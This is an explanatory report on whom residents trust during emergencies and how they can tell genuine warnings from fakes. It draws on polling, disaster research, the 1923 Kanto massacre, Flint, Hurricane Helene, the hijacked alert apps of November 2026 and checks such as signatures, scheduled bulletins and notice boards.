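Few surveys ask whom people would believe in an emergency. *National Resilience* (2026), by the British polling company Verian, found that 63% of respondents would completely or mostly trust the emergency services to tell them how to respond. Only about a third said the same of the government, traditional media, or friends and family. The low figure for friends and family suggests that people don't simply believe those closest to them.

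Believing a source is also different from expecting it to cope with an emergency. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026), only 14% of 10,791 adults thought their local council, emergency services and utilities, taken together, were largely or totally prepared for one. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Public has low confidence in disaster preparedness of European governments* reports that across 121 countries, 40% of people thought their national government was well prepared for a disaster and 37% thought their local government was, though Europeans had more confidence in local government.

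People's trust in a speaker depends on occupation as well as distance. In Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025), 92% of British adults trusted nurses to tell the truth and 90% trusted engineers. Process Engineering's *In engineers we trust* (2025) reports that trust in police officers and local councillors had fallen most since 2024. A British water company addressing a worried town might do better to have an engineer speak than a councillor.

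### What makes a source believable

According to the sociologist Gary Alan Fine (2007), in *Rumor, Trust and Civil Society*, people judge whoever brings them a claim by asking whether the speaker is in a position to know, has a motive to distort the truth, and has misled them before. A water utility knows the most about its pumps but also has the most to lose by admitting that hackers got into them. A neighbor has no motive to lie but has never seen the pumps, so asking both makes up for the weakness of each.

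Richard Peters, Vincent Covello and David McCallum surveyed people about environmental risks for a 1997 study and found that trust depended on whether people saw a source as knowledgeable, as open and honest, and as caring. Sources gained the most trust by defying their stereotypes, companies by showing concern and citizens' groups by showing expertise. A utility under attack may therefore gain less trust from giving technical detail than from showing that its staff care about customers.

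Candor can have a short-term disadvantage. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues published experiments in which more than 13,000 Danes and Americans read about a hypothetical Covid-19 vaccine. Openness about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people any more willing to take it. If the same holds for water, a utility that says "we don't yet know whether the water is safe, so boil it" will alarm some customers today, but customers will be more likely to believe its next notice.

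Living in the same community helps officials earn trust partly because it makes them accountable. A fire chief who misleads a small town still has to live among the people he misled. Being heard matters too. The OECD found that the strongest influence on trust in local government was whether people thought they could voice an opinion on decisions affecting their community.

Groups also judge the same statement against different histories. Fine describes research with Patricia Turner on rumors among black and white Americans. Many black Americans judged claims about racist plots in light of the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors watched black men's syphilis progress after a cure was available. White Americans seldom had the study in mind. When a health department tells a whole city its water is safe, black and white residents may therefore judge the message very differently.

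### Does trust change what people do?

Trusting people tend to follow official instructions more, but that could be because they differ in other ways, such as income or politics. During the 2014–15 Ebola epidemic, Robert Blair, Benjamin Morse and Lily Tsai surveyed 1,572 people in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia. Those who distrusted the government took fewer precautions against Ebola and were less likely to obey social distancing rules. They knew as much about the disease as everybody else, so giving them more information about it would probably not have helped.

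Better evidence comes from an experiment that was already under way in Sierra Leone when Ebola arrived. Darin Christensen and colleagues (2021) had randomly assigned some of 254 clinics to one of two programs. In one, residents met clinic staff to discuss problems and agree on improvements. In the other, staff competed for awards. During the epidemic, areas whose clinics had been in either program reported 62% more Ebola cases, probably because people with symptoms were more willing to come forward. The meetings also reduced deaths from Ebola. The experiment shows that work done before a crisis can change behavior during one, but it can't separate the effect of trust from that of good service, because the programs improved the clinics as well as their reputations.

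Trust can also make people less careful. A 2013 review by Gisela Wachinger and colleagues of research on natural hazards found that people who trust the authorities or their flood defenses often prepare less, because they believe someone else has dealt with the danger.

### Aldrich on ties between neighbors

Political scientist Daniel Aldrich moved to New Orleans in the summer of 2005 and lost his home to Hurricane Katrina weeks later. He has since become the best-known advocate of the view that social capital, meaning people's ties to and trust in one another, matters more to disaster recovery than money or physical infrastructure.

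Daniel Aldrich's 2012 book *Building Resilience* compares recoveries from four disasters: the earthquakes in Tokyo in 1923 and Kobe in 1995, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami in Tamil Nadu, India, and Hurricane Katrina. For Tokyo, he followed 39 neighborhoods during rebuilding, measuring social capital by voter turnout and political demonstrations, and recovery by population growth. Neighborhoods with more civic activity regained people faster. Social capital predicted the speed of recovery better than earthquake damage, wealth or education did.

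Aldrich and the economist Yasuyuki Sawada then studied survival in the tsunami of March 11, 2011, which killed nobody in some towns on Japan's northeastern coast and about 10% of the population in others. Aldrich and Sawada (2015) found that death rates across 133 municipalities depended on the height of the wave, social capital and support for the long-governing Liberal Democratic Party. Aldrich's explanation is that many people had about 40 minutes between the earthquake and the tsunami, and those who couldn't walk to high ground alone needed someone to knock on the door and take them.

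Aldrich and Sawada used low crime rates as a stand-in for social capital because nobody had surveyed these towns about trust. This is the study's weak point, since quiet towns differ from busier ones in many ways that the statistical controls may not fully capture. Close ties also led to deaths that day. More than 250 volunteer firefighters died or disappeared, some while closing floodgates or persuading neighbors to leave. People on that coast have an old saying, *tsunami tendenko*, that everyone should run for their own life without waiting for family.

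The studies also measure survival and population growth, not whether people had accurate information. They support the idea that a knock on the door gets people moving, which is useful in a chemical release or a flood. They provide much less evidence on whether close-knit neighbors would correctly identify who had hacked the waterworks.

Aldrich's own work contains evidence that local ties can do harm. He and Kevin Crook studied where officials put trailers for people left homeless by Hurricane Katrina. Neighborhoods with higher voter turnout got fewer trailers because organized residents had used their ties to keep strangers out.

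### Klinenberg on the 1995 Chicago heat wave

About 739 more people than usual died in Chicago during a week of extreme heat in July 1995. Many were old and died alone with their windows closed. In *Heat Wave* (2002), the sociologist Eric Klinenberg asked why neighborhoods with similar statistics had such different death rates.

Klinenberg mainly compared North Lawndale and South Lawndale, adjacent areas on the West Side with similar shares of old people who were poor or lived alone. North Lawndale had about 40 deaths per 100,000 residents and South Lawndale about 4. He spent time in both. North Lawndale, which was almost entirely black, had lost most of its shops, jobs and people, and older residents were afraid to go out. South Lawndale was mostly Latino, and its crowded sidewalks and busy stores drew old people out of hot apartments and into contact with others. He argued that these conditions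 explained most of the gap, rather than ethnic traditions of looking after the old.

Mitchell Duneier, another sociologist, accused Klinenberg of an ecological fallacy, drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about areas. North Lawndale was a lonely place to grow old, but the people who died there were not necessarily the lonely ones. Duneier traced people who had known most of North Lawndale's dead and reported that many had not been living alone or isolated. Klinenberg replied that Duneier was relying on hearsay, years after the event, about people who could no longer speak for themselves. Only 19 people died in North Lawndale and 3 in South Lawndale, so a few more or fewer deaths would have changed the ratio a good deal.

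Jan Semenza and colleagues (1996) matched 339 people who had died in the heat with 339 similar neighbors who had survived. Living alone roughly doubled the odds of dying, and a working air conditioner cut them by about 70%. Duneier's objection doesn't apply to this study because it compared individuals. Christopher Browning and colleagues (2006) compared neighborhoods across the city. Deaths were higher where local business had declined, as Klinenberg would predict, but the study found no direct effect from how much neighbors socialized. So isolation was dangerous in Chicago, but the evidence that friendly neighborhoods saved people is weaker than the book's fame suggests. Shops may have mattered more than friendship because they give people a reason to leave home.

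Officials were slow to say what was happening. Mayor Richard M. Daley publicly questioned the medical examiner's death count while bodies were still arriving at the morgue, but later analysis supported the count.

### Hurricane Helene in western North Carolina, 2024

Hurricane Helene came ashore in Florida late on September 26, 2024. By the next morning floods and landslides had struck the mountains of western North Carolina, where more than 100 people died. The storm brought down power lines, cut fiber cables and washed out the roads that repair crews needed. Most cell sites in the worst-hit counties stopped working. In Asheville, the region's largest city, the flood wrecked the pipes from the main reservoir, and residents went 53 days without drinkable tap water.

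People couldn't call for help or tell relatives that they were alive, and many learned what had happened from the radio. Blue Ridge Public Radio in Asheville stayed on the air and broadcast Buncombe County's daily briefings live. The briefings covered practical matters such as where to get water, which roads were open and how to report someone missing. The station also put up a text-only version of its website that would load on a weak signal. The commercial station WWNC dropped its normal programs, and its presenters passed on messages from people looking for relatives. Churches became supply points, where people who came for food and water could also exchange news.

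Meanwhile, false claims about federal aid spread across the country. One was that FEMA would give survivors only $750, but that was a first payment for urgent needs, and people could apply for much more. Others were that the payment was a loan that would cost people their land, that FEMA was confiscating donations, and that the money had gone to migrants. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, repeated the claim about migrants at rallies. Another false claim was that the government had steered the storm to get at lithium deposits near the village of Chimney Rock.

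The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that tracks extremism online, found that 33 posts on X containing debunked claims had drawn about 160 million views by October 7. Few phones worked in the disaster area, so most of those viewers must have been outside it. The group also found antisemitic abuse aimed at officials, including Asheville's mayor, Esther Manheimer, so being local didn't protect her.

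Some of the most useful corrections came from local Republicans. Kevin Corbin, a state senator, asked people on Facebook to help stop the "conspiracy theory junk". Chuck Edwards, the area's congressman, published a list of false stories, including the one about lithium, and answered each. Both men passed Fine's test of motive because they were contradicting claims that helped their own party's campaign a month before an election. Nobody seems to have measured how many minds they changed.

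On Saturday, October 12, a federal official emailed other agencies that National Guard troops had met truckloads of armed militia who said they were "hunting FEMA". Staff left parts of Rutherford County, and FEMA stopped sending teams door to door there, so survivors without phone service lost their easiest way to apply for aid. The sheriff's office then reported that there had been no truckloads. Deputies had arrested one man, who had a rifle and a handgun, and charged him over a threat to FEMA workers. The threat was real, but FEMA had stopped its visits because of a rumor spread through official email. It resumed them within days.

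AI-made images played a smaller part. The best known showed a crying girl in a boat, clutching a puppy. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, shared it and, when others pointed out that it was fake, replied that its origin didn't matter because it stood for what people were going through. The picture made the suffering, and the supposed federal neglect, more vivid for people who were already angry, but it contained no false instructions. There is no good evidence that it held up relief work, whereas the claims about aid, which didn't need AI, gave people a reason to refuse money and fear the staff who offered it.

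Some evidence later supported that distrust. In November, FEMA fired a supervisor who, after the next hurricane, had told her team in Florida to skip houses with Trump signs.

### The Kanto massacre, 1923

An earthquake struck Tokyo and Yokohama at noon on September 1, 1923, and the quake and the fires that followed killed about 105,000 people. Telephone and telegraph lines failed. The fires destroyed most of Tokyo's newspaper offices, and Japan had no radio broadcasting yet. By evening people were saying that Koreans, who had come to Japan as colonial subjects and mostly did low-paid labor, were setting fires, poisoning wells and preparing an uprising.

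Men formed more than 3,000 vigilante groups across the region to protect their streets. Many joined through associations of army reservists, youth clubs and volunteer fire companies, which researchers would count as social capital. The groups set up checkpoints, made passers-by say phrases that Korean speakers found hard to pronounce, and killed people who failed. Some of the dead were Chinese, and some were Japanese people with unfamiliar accents.

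The authorities made the violence worse. Police officers repeated the rumors and urged residents to be on guard. On September 3 a senior Home Ministry official used a navy radio station to tell governors around the country that Koreans were committing arson. Soldiers and police also took part in the killings. The government changed course within days and called for restraint, but by then officials had backed the rumors the vigilantes believed. The government counted about 230 Korean dead at the time. Korean investigators counted more than 6,000, and a Japanese government panel much later estimated that killings caused between one and several percent of all deaths in the disaster, which implies at least 1,000.

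A careful resident who checked the rumor as disaster researchers describe, with a neighbor, a policeman and a higher official, would have heard it confirmed three times. The sources looked independent, but all were repeating the same story. Aldrich's 39 recovering neighborhoods were in this city, after this earthquake, so strong local ties could help people hunt their neighbors as well as rebuild.

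Tsunekichi Okawa, the police chief in the Tsurumi district of Yokohama, behaved differently and sheltered about 300 people from a mob. According to a well-known account, he drank from a bottle that the crowd said held poison. He had authority and lived among the people in the crowd, but he also gave them evidence they could see for themselves.

### Flint, 2014–2015

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, then run by a state-appointed manager, switched its water supply to the Flint River to save money. The treatment plant didn't add the chemicals that stop old pipes from corroding, and lead began to dissolve into the water. Residents complained almost at once about the water's color, smell and taste, and about rashes.

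Officials told Flint's residents for well over a year that their water was safe. In July 2015 the mayor, Dayne Walling, drank a cup of it on local television. The same month, a spokesman for the state's environment agency said that anyone worried about lead in the water "can relax". Walling's gesture resembled Okawa's, but drinking one cup could not show that the water was safe, because nobody can see or taste lead in water and it does its harm over months, above all to children.

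The correct information also came from local people, with outside help. LeeAnne Walters, a mother whose son had lead poisoning, pressed for tests and contacted Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech. Residents collected samples from hundreds of homes for his team. Mona Hanna-Attisha, a pediatrician at a Flint hospital, compared children's blood tests from before and after the switch. The share of children under five with high lead levels had risen from 2.4% to 4.9%. State officials first dismissed her findings, then accepted them, and Flint returned to its old supply in October 2015.

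Flint residents who believed the mayor because he was one of them were worse off than those who believed a professor 500 miles away. Hanna-Attisha and Walters had evidence that others could check, while the mayor had only assurances from the plant and the state. His sincerity made those assurances more persuasive but no more accurate. During an attack, a mayor could easily repeat an altered control-room reading in the same way.

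### Who is outside the network

Information passed between neighbors doesn't reach people who don't know any. In the Cabinet Office survey, 20% of adults said they had nobody to stay with if they had to leave home. In the United States, Pew Research Center found that 12% of adults know none of their neighbors. The Survey Center on American Life's *Strangers Next Door* reports that the share of Americans who talk to neighbors at least a few times a week fell from 59% in 2012 to 40%.

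People also tend to trust neighbors who are like them. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, more than two thirds of Americans who saw their neighbors as similar to them in race, politics and education trusted most or all of them, compared with 44% of all adults. Someone of another faith or race may live on a street for years without joining the neighbors' phone chain. Aldrich found that villages in Tamil Nadu with strong organizations got more aid after the tsunami, but those organizations often kept Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste order, and other outsiders off the aid lists.

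In Flint, too, early notices about lead were mostly in English, and some Spanish speakers learned of the danger months after everybody else. Some sites handing out bottled water asked for identification, so immigrants without legal status stayed away. Some also didn't open the door to the uniformed soldiers who later brought water and filters. Local ties alone would not have reached these households either, because the residents with the most ties did not speak Spanish.

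### Fewer local reporters

A local newsroom is one of the few sources paid to question both rumors and the claims of local officials. In Flint, much of the pressure on officials came from reporters. One of them, Curt Guyette, worked for the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan, which had hired him as a journalist because it thought too little reporting was being done.

Northwestern University's *State of Local News* report for 2025 counted 213 US counties with no local news source and another 1,524 with only one. The country has lost more than a third of its newspapers since 2005. Attention to local news has also fallen, according to Pew Research Center's *Local News Fact Sheet* (2026), and people who still follow it are moving from print and television to digital sources. In July 2025 Congress withdrew the federal funding for public broadcasting that had helped support stations like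 the one in Asheville.

The best evidence that newspaper closures weaken oversight comes from local governments' borrowing costs. Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy (2020) found that when a newspaper closes, local governments pay 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more to borrow over the long run, apparently because lenders expect them to be run less carefully. That is up to $11,000 a year on a $10 million bond. No comparable study has tested whether towns without a newspaper handle rumors worse in an emergency, though their residents have one fewer place to check them.

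People usually still get local news from somewhere. According to the American Press Institute's *American teens and adults hold more positive views of local news*, about three in four Americans now get it from outlets, from community groups such as churches and schools, or from local creators online. A neighbor who runs the town's Facebook group may keep people well informed, but she can't leave work to attend a utility board meeting, and in a crisis she may be without power herself.

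Some websites imitate the local newspapers that closed, using names that sound like those of ordinary papers. By June 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted 1,265 partisan websites posing as local news in the United States, slightly more than the number of daily newspapers still publishing. Someone who searches for her town's name and the word "water" during an outage may find one of these sites first and reasonably give it the trust that Americans still give local news.

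## How can residents tell a genuine instruction from a false one?

Choosing a source to trust helps only if the message really came from that source. Authentication means confirming that it did. Attackers who get into an official channel can defeat most of the usual checks, because their messages do come from a channel people trust. This happened to emergency apps in both Ukraine and Russia on the same night in 2026.

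### The false nuclear alerts of November 1, 2026

Air Alert is a phone app that warns Ukrainians of incoming missiles and drones. The Ukrainian company Ajax Systems launched it in 2022 with government support, and it had 6.6 million active users by January 2026. At about 10:48 p.m. on Sunday, November 1, it began sending false warnings of radiation, a chemical threat and street fighting in Kyiv. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps*, reports that the alerts looked genuine and used the same voice as the app's real emergency alerts.

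The intruders got into the control panel from which the duty operator sends alerts, not into anyone's phone, according to the developers' explanation in 24 Канал's *Розробники "Повітряної тривоги" дали розлогий коментар про злам застосунка* (2026). Reports of the attack don't mention AI, and an intruder who can send alerts through the official system has little need for a deepfake.

Some of the hackers' messages contained clues that they were false. ABC News' *Ukraine and Russia both report cyberattacks on emergency apps* (2026) describes misspelled English and a mix of Russian and Ukrainian. *Residents Horrified as Hackers Seize Control of Emergency Alert System* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a message that began "Hi!" and told people not to worry because an Oreshnik, a Russian missile that can carry nuclear warheads, was on its way. But chatbots can write fluent Ukrainian, so residents can't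 rely on future forgers to make such mistakes.

Ukraine's Air Force announced on Telegram that the app had probably been compromised, and the developers suspended it for about an hour. Officials were expecting a large Russian strike within days. Then a second false story spread, that the app had infected people's phones or leaked their data. The developers called this a deliberate attempt to make people delete the app, which would have left them without a working alarm.

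Around three hours after the Ukrainian attack, hackers got into the app of Russia's Emergencies Ministry and told people that nuclear warheads had been launched. The message told them to store three weeks' food and take shelter in basements. The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine* (2026) reports identical warnings in at least ten regions. The warnings also appeared on the ministry's channels on Telegram and Max, a Russian messaging service, so a resident who doubted the app and checked one of those channels could have found the same false warning.

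The text was full of profanity and named a Ukrainian interceptor drone as the warheads' carrier, so anyone who knew about drones could tell it was false. A Kyiv hacking group called DC8044 claimed responsibility for the Russian attack. The Insider found no confirmation that the same people were behind both.

### Hijacked broadcasts

Radio worked well in the Iberian blackout, but attackers can take over radio stations too. The US Emergency Alert System lets officials interrupt radio and television with a warning that opens with distinctive tones. In February 2013 hackers used it to tell viewers of a Montana television station that the dead were rising from their graves. Stations had not changed the factory passwords on their alert equipment.

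Twelve years later, attackers were still getting in through badly secured equipment. On November 23, 2025, they reached a device that carried a Houston FM station's audio from the studio to the transmitter and made it play their audio instead. The Houston station and a public radio station serving Richmond, Virginia, broadcast false alert tones and a song with racist lyrics within three days of each other, according to Radio World's *FCC Warns of Cybersecurity Risks After Texas, Virginia Breaches*. Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* (2025) reports that the Houston staff restored normal programming within the hour.

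Both stations pointed to their backup equipment. Houston was running from its backup transmitter site, and Richmond's backup audio source switched on automatically when it detected silence. A station may well be using similar equipment during a long power cut, so its weakest equipment could be on the air when listeners most need the station.

In a notice quoted by the Texas Association of Broadcasters, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, warned that such attacks "can compromise trust" in the alert system. In June 2026 it adopted the system's first mandatory cybersecurity standards (Coats (2026), *After Cyber Attacks, FCC Mandates EAS Security for Radio*). The draft rules told stations to change default passwords, install security patches and add firewalls (Coats (2026), *FCC Moves to Harden EAS Security After String of Radio Hacks*). The standards took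 effect on September 29, after an FCC document limited the password rule to a narrower range of equipment (Hormell (2026), *FCC Answers FAQ On EAS Cybersecurity Changes*). They should make attacks like those in Houston and Montana harder, but would do less against an intruder sitting at an operator's panel.

Changing stations doesn't always expose a fake either. In February 2023, false air raid warnings aired on radio and television in several Russian regions. The Insider cites a Russian newspaper's report that the attackers had imitated a satellite's signal. If several stations took their programs from that satellite, changing stations would have seemed to confirm the warning.

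### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature is a number that software calculates from a message and a secret key. The sender keeps the secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signer held the secret key and that nobody has changed the message since. If a forger changes "boil" to "drink" in a signed notice, the check fails. US agencies already sign the alerts they send through the federal system to broadcasters and phone companies.

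A valid signature doesn't prove that the person using the key was authorized to use it, or that the message is true. An intruder at an operator's panel would probably get a valid signature on every fake message, because the system signs whatever is sent from the panel. Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018 came from an authorized employee, so it would also have passed a signature check.

Signing also protects a message only as far as the last device that checks it. In 2019 Gyuhong Lee and colleagues showed that phones would accept a fake US presidential alert from a transmitter imitating a phone mast. They estimated that four portable one-watt transmitters could reach almost all of a 50,000-seat stadium. Agencies sign real alerts when they send them to the phone company, but the phone receives no signature it can check. For phones to check alerts, phone makers and network operators would have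 to agree on a method and put the right keys on every handset.

A phone that already holds the sender's public key can check a message's digital signature without a connection, but the message can't arrive over the mobile network once the masts' batteries run out. An announcement from a loudspeaker van has no digital signature to check. A town could print a signed code on its paper notices for phones to scan, but someone could photocopy last week's all-clear and pin it up today, so the code would have to include the date and place. Residents would also need a charged phone with the right software.

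A signature also stops proving anything if someone learns to forge it without the secret key. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) reports that, while testing unreleased models, each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so the statement doesn't show whether the weaknesses affect signatures or any alert system. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect newer US standards meant to resist quantum computers. Agencies that sign alerts should ask their suppliers when they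 will move to those standards. For now, weak passwords are the more pressing problem, since none of the hijacks described here is known to have involved breaking cryptography.

### Labels on pictures and video

Two kinds of label are supposed to help people judge pictures. A watermark is a hidden signal, such as tiny changes to the pixels, that an AI company builds into whatever its model produces, so it is evidence that a particular model made the image. Content credentials, under a standard called C2PA, are a signed record that a camera or editing program attaches to a file. They show when someone took or changed the picture, and are evidence of which device or program signed the record. Neither label shows whether a bridge in the picture is still standing.

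*Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) reviews the weaknesses of watermarks. Attackers have removed up to 99% of the signal by paraphrasing text, resizing images, adding noise or running the content through a model again. Researchers have also forged watermarks, which makes genuine work look synthetic. The big companies' schemes don't work together, and freely downloadable models may have no watermark at all. The paper reports no experiment of its own, and its main objection is that people treat "AI-generated" labels as a guide to who made the content or whether it is accurate. It also warns, reasonably, that people used to labels may assume that anything unlabelled is real.

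Labels on AI-generated content could mislead residents during an outage. A forger can use a free model that adds no label. If a city has a chatbot translate its boil-water notice into Somali, the accurate translation may be labeled as AI-generated. Someone could also add a forged watermark to a mayor's real video, giving people who already distrust her a reason to ignore it. Software that tries to spot unmarked fakes is not a reliable alternative, since the detectors tested on short disaster posts did about as well as guessing.

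Credentials suit emergency agencies better than detecting fakes does, because an agency only has to mark its own pictures. In *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, Beaty (2025) recommends that agencies publish images with credentials and that platforms display them prominently, but reports that platforms have hardly adopted them. The credential is also lost when someone takes a screenshot or looks at the picture on a neighbor's phone, as many people do when the network is down.

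### Checks that work without a network

A town can decide in advance when and where it will give out information, and print the details on something people keep, like the water bill. Suppose residents of the fictional town of Ashford know that the utility broadcasts at 8 a.m., 1 p.m. and 6 p.m. on 98.1 FM, and that staff post the same notice at the fire station. A forger then has to break into a scheduled broadcast or post a fake notice in person, whereas without these arrangements a text from another continent would be enough. If a message isn't in the next bulletin, it is probably false.

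Residents can't wait for the next scheduled bulletin if chlorine is leaking. Between bulletins, they can compare the harm of obeying a fake message with the harm of ignoring a real one. Boiling water unnecessarily wastes some fuel, while ignoring a real notice could mean days of illness, so residents should boil first and check afterward. After an all-clear, they should check before they stop boiling, because a few more hours of boiling does no harm but trusting a fake might. Evacuation orders are harder to judge, because obeying a fake one could send a family toward the danger. If there is time, the family should look outside and ask somebody before driving.

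US broadcast stations used to keep lists of code words in sealed envelopes to authenticate national emergency messages. On February 20, 1971, an operator at the warning center in Colorado loaded the wrong tape during a routine test and sent a real emergency message with the correct code word, "hatefulness". Many stations ignored it because it arrived when a test was due. The center then took about 40 minutes to send a cancellation with the right code word. The code word had worked as designed, but it could not show that the message was sent by mistake.

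A code word is weak protection for a whole town because an attacker can learn it along with everyone else, and anyone who hears it on the air can repeat it. It works better in a small group, for example if a fire chief gives ten volunteers a printed list of words and uses each one once. Families can use a code word too, and the FBI recommended this in December 2024 because criminals were cloning relatives' voices. In 1940 BBC newsreaders began giving their names on air so that listeners would learn their voices and notice an impostor. Cloned voices now fool most listeners, so that method no longer works by itself.

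Calling back is the simplest check while phones still work. The resident hangs up or ignores the text, then dials a number she already has on a bill or the fridge door, not one given in the message. This works even if the caller has faked the number on her screen. Everyone may call at once, so a small utility needs a recorded message on that line, which staff update with each bulletin. If the phones are dead, she has to walk to the notice board.

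Paper notices can be forged, but even if an AI model writes many versions, someone has to post them in person and risk being seen. Staff can make forgery harder by using a locked glass case and marking each notice with a number, the time, the name of the person who posted it and when the next one is due. The numbers also let readers see when a notice is missing and ask about it.

### Declarations made in advance

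Some governments tell residents well before any attack that claims of surrender will be false. Sweden's civil defense booklet, sent to more than five million households from November 2024, says that the country will never surrender if attacked and that "any suggestion to the contrary is false". A Swedish wartime booklet from 1943 said something similar. Taiwan's 2025 public safety guide says that, during an invasion, any claim that the government has surrendered or the nation has been defeated is false.

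A reader who has the booklet at home doesn't have to judge whether a video, voice or website telling people to stop fighting is genuine, because the government has committed itself never to send that message. The drawback is that if the government ever did want people to stop fighting, it would already have told them not to believe it. There seems to be no test of how many readers would remember this commitment during an attack.

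A water utility can help residents spot false messages by listing things it will never do. It might promise never to put a link in an emergency text, never to ask for a payment or password, and never to end a boil-water notice by text alone. On November 1, the developers of Air Alert had to ask users not to open links in suspicious notifications. A promise never to send links would have given users the same advice beforehand. The utility then has to keep its promises, because a single genuine text with a link would teach customers to ignore the rule.

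### Two checks that share a source

When the fake alerts went out on November 1, some loudspeakers in Ukraine's Lviv region also played the radiation signal. Most belonged to small systems at individual sites, which take their signal directly from the official online alert map, according to Твоє місто's *Фейкова ядерна тривога і сирени* (2026). Someone who doubted the app and then heard a loudspeaker would have had good reason to believe the alert.

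The regional administration said its warning system has several parts with no software connecting them: sirens and loudspeakers, 20 broadcasters, Telegram channels and the app. It called a simultaneous attack on all of them very unlikely and advised people to check several. That is good advice, but people can't always tell which parts share a source, as the loudspeakers showed. eTryvoga, another Ukrainian alert service, also had to stop passing on warnings automatically.

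Checking an alarming message against a trusted local source can greatly change how likely a resident should think it is genuine. In an invented example, only one in ten alarming messages during an attack is genuine. Staff at Ashford's fire station phone the utility before posting anything on the station's notice board, so 90% of genuine messages appear there but only 2% of fakes. A message that appears on the board is therefore about 83% likely to be genuine.

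Out of 1,000 messages, 100 are genuine and 900 are fake. The board shows 90 of the genuine ones and 18 of the fakes, so a message that a resident finds there has a 90 in 108 chance, or about 83%, of being genuine.

Now suppose that the staff save time by copying the board from the same online feed that sends the texts, so that 60% of fakes reach it. The board shows the same 90 genuine messages, but also 540 fakes, and the probability that a posted message is genuine falls to 90/630, or about 14%. Although the board looks the same as before, walking to the fire station to check it now raises the probability only from 10% to 14%.

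| How staff fill the board | Genuine messages posted | Fakes posted | Chance a posted message is genuine | Chance a missing message is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They phone the utility first | 90% | 2% | 83% | 1% |
| They copy the online feed | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| They phone first, but it is the first half hour | 20% | 2% | 53% | 8% |

The last row shows what happens when careful checking delays posting, so that staff have posted only a fifth of the genuine messages so far. Finding a message on the board still helps a good deal. Not finding it means almost nothing, because the chance that it is genuine drops only from 10% to 8%. Residents need to know that the board runs late, or they will take a message's absence as proof of a hoax.

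The results also depend on how common fakes are. If nine in ten messages were genuine, as might be true in an ordinary year, people would do better to act on a message at once than to check it first.

A second check counts as separate evidence only if it is independent of the first. Three people repeating one story count as one source, as with the rumors about Koreans in Tokyo in 1923. A town can test its own channels by listing who enters the messages for each one, on which computer and with which login. Two channels that share a login should count as one. The list should also include each channel's supplier, because the CodeRED attack took out the alert service of many counties at once.

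### Warning people about fakes beforehand

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim, or a common trick, before they meet it. Ukraine's government tried it on March 2, 2022, days into the full-scale invasion, when its strategic communications center warned that Russia might release a faked video of President Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering. Two weeks later hackers put such a video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. Few people seem to have believed it, but the fake was clumsy and Zelensky answered it quickly, so the warning alone doesn't explain why.

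The best-known experiments are by Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), who tested short videos about tricks such as scapegoating and emotional language on nearly 30,000 people. When they ran the videos as advertisements on YouTube, viewers tested within a day were about five percentage points better at recognizing the trick. The gain was small, though the advertisements were cheap, and recognizing a trick in a quiz doesn't show that someone would ignore a fake all-clear.

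Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalyzed experiments on games that teach the same tricks. They found that players had mostly become more likely to call any item false, including true ones, and were no better at telling true items from false ones. If a town's campaign had that effect, residents would ignore some real boil-water notices as well as some fakes. The experiment on AI-made images described earlier found no such side effect, so the result may depend on the kind of training. None of these studies used emergency warnings, and Beaty recommends prebunking fake warnings but cites no trial of it.

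Since the danger is that people will become suspicious of all warnings, it is probably better to teach them what a genuine one looks like than to show them fakes. Lviv's regional administration does this for radiation in *Що робити у разі радіаційної небезпеки*. A real warning starts with a signal lasting three to five minutes. A message then gives the place, time and scale of the emergency, its effects and what to do. Residents who knew this would have recognized that a message opening with "Hi!" was not an official radiation warning. Forgers can copy this format, but they can't so easily put a notice on the board at the fire station, so the most useful thing to teach is where to check.

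### Wording an official statement

Emergency communicators commonly advise officials to tell people what they know, what they don't know and when they will give their next update. The evidence for admitting uncertainty is fairly good. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a range around a number lowered trust in the number and its source only slightly. Vague verbal hedges lowered trust more, so "between 200 and 400 homes" is better than "some uncertainty remains about the number of homes".

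An announcement that sounds too certain can lose more trust if it is later contradicted. In a 2022 experiment by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues, 328 British adults read an announcement about a hypothetical Covid-19 vaccine that either sounded certain or stated its uncertainties. After they read conflicting information, trust and willingness to be vaccinated fell more among those who had read the confident version. The sample was small and the study wasn't about infrastructure, but a utility in the first hours of an attack is quite likely to have to correct itself.

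There seem to be no experiments on announcing the time of the next update, so the case for it is mostly practical. People who know that the utility will give its next update at six have less reason to search for news at four, and a supposed update that arrives at four looks suspicious.

Kyiv's city government worded its November 1 correction well, telling residents which channel to ignore and which to use. It said that Air Alert had probably suffered hostile interference, that the city's own app and the street sirens were working normally, and that the city was not under an air alert at that moment, according to InternetUA's *"Радіаційна небезпека!" і "Вуличні бої!" Невідомі зламали додаток "Повітряна тривога"* (2026). Ukraine's digital ministry added instructions for switching on cell broadcast alerts, which 24 Канал's *Жодної радіаційної загрози немає* (2026) published at midnight. The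 instructions were useful, but they would have helped people more before the attack.

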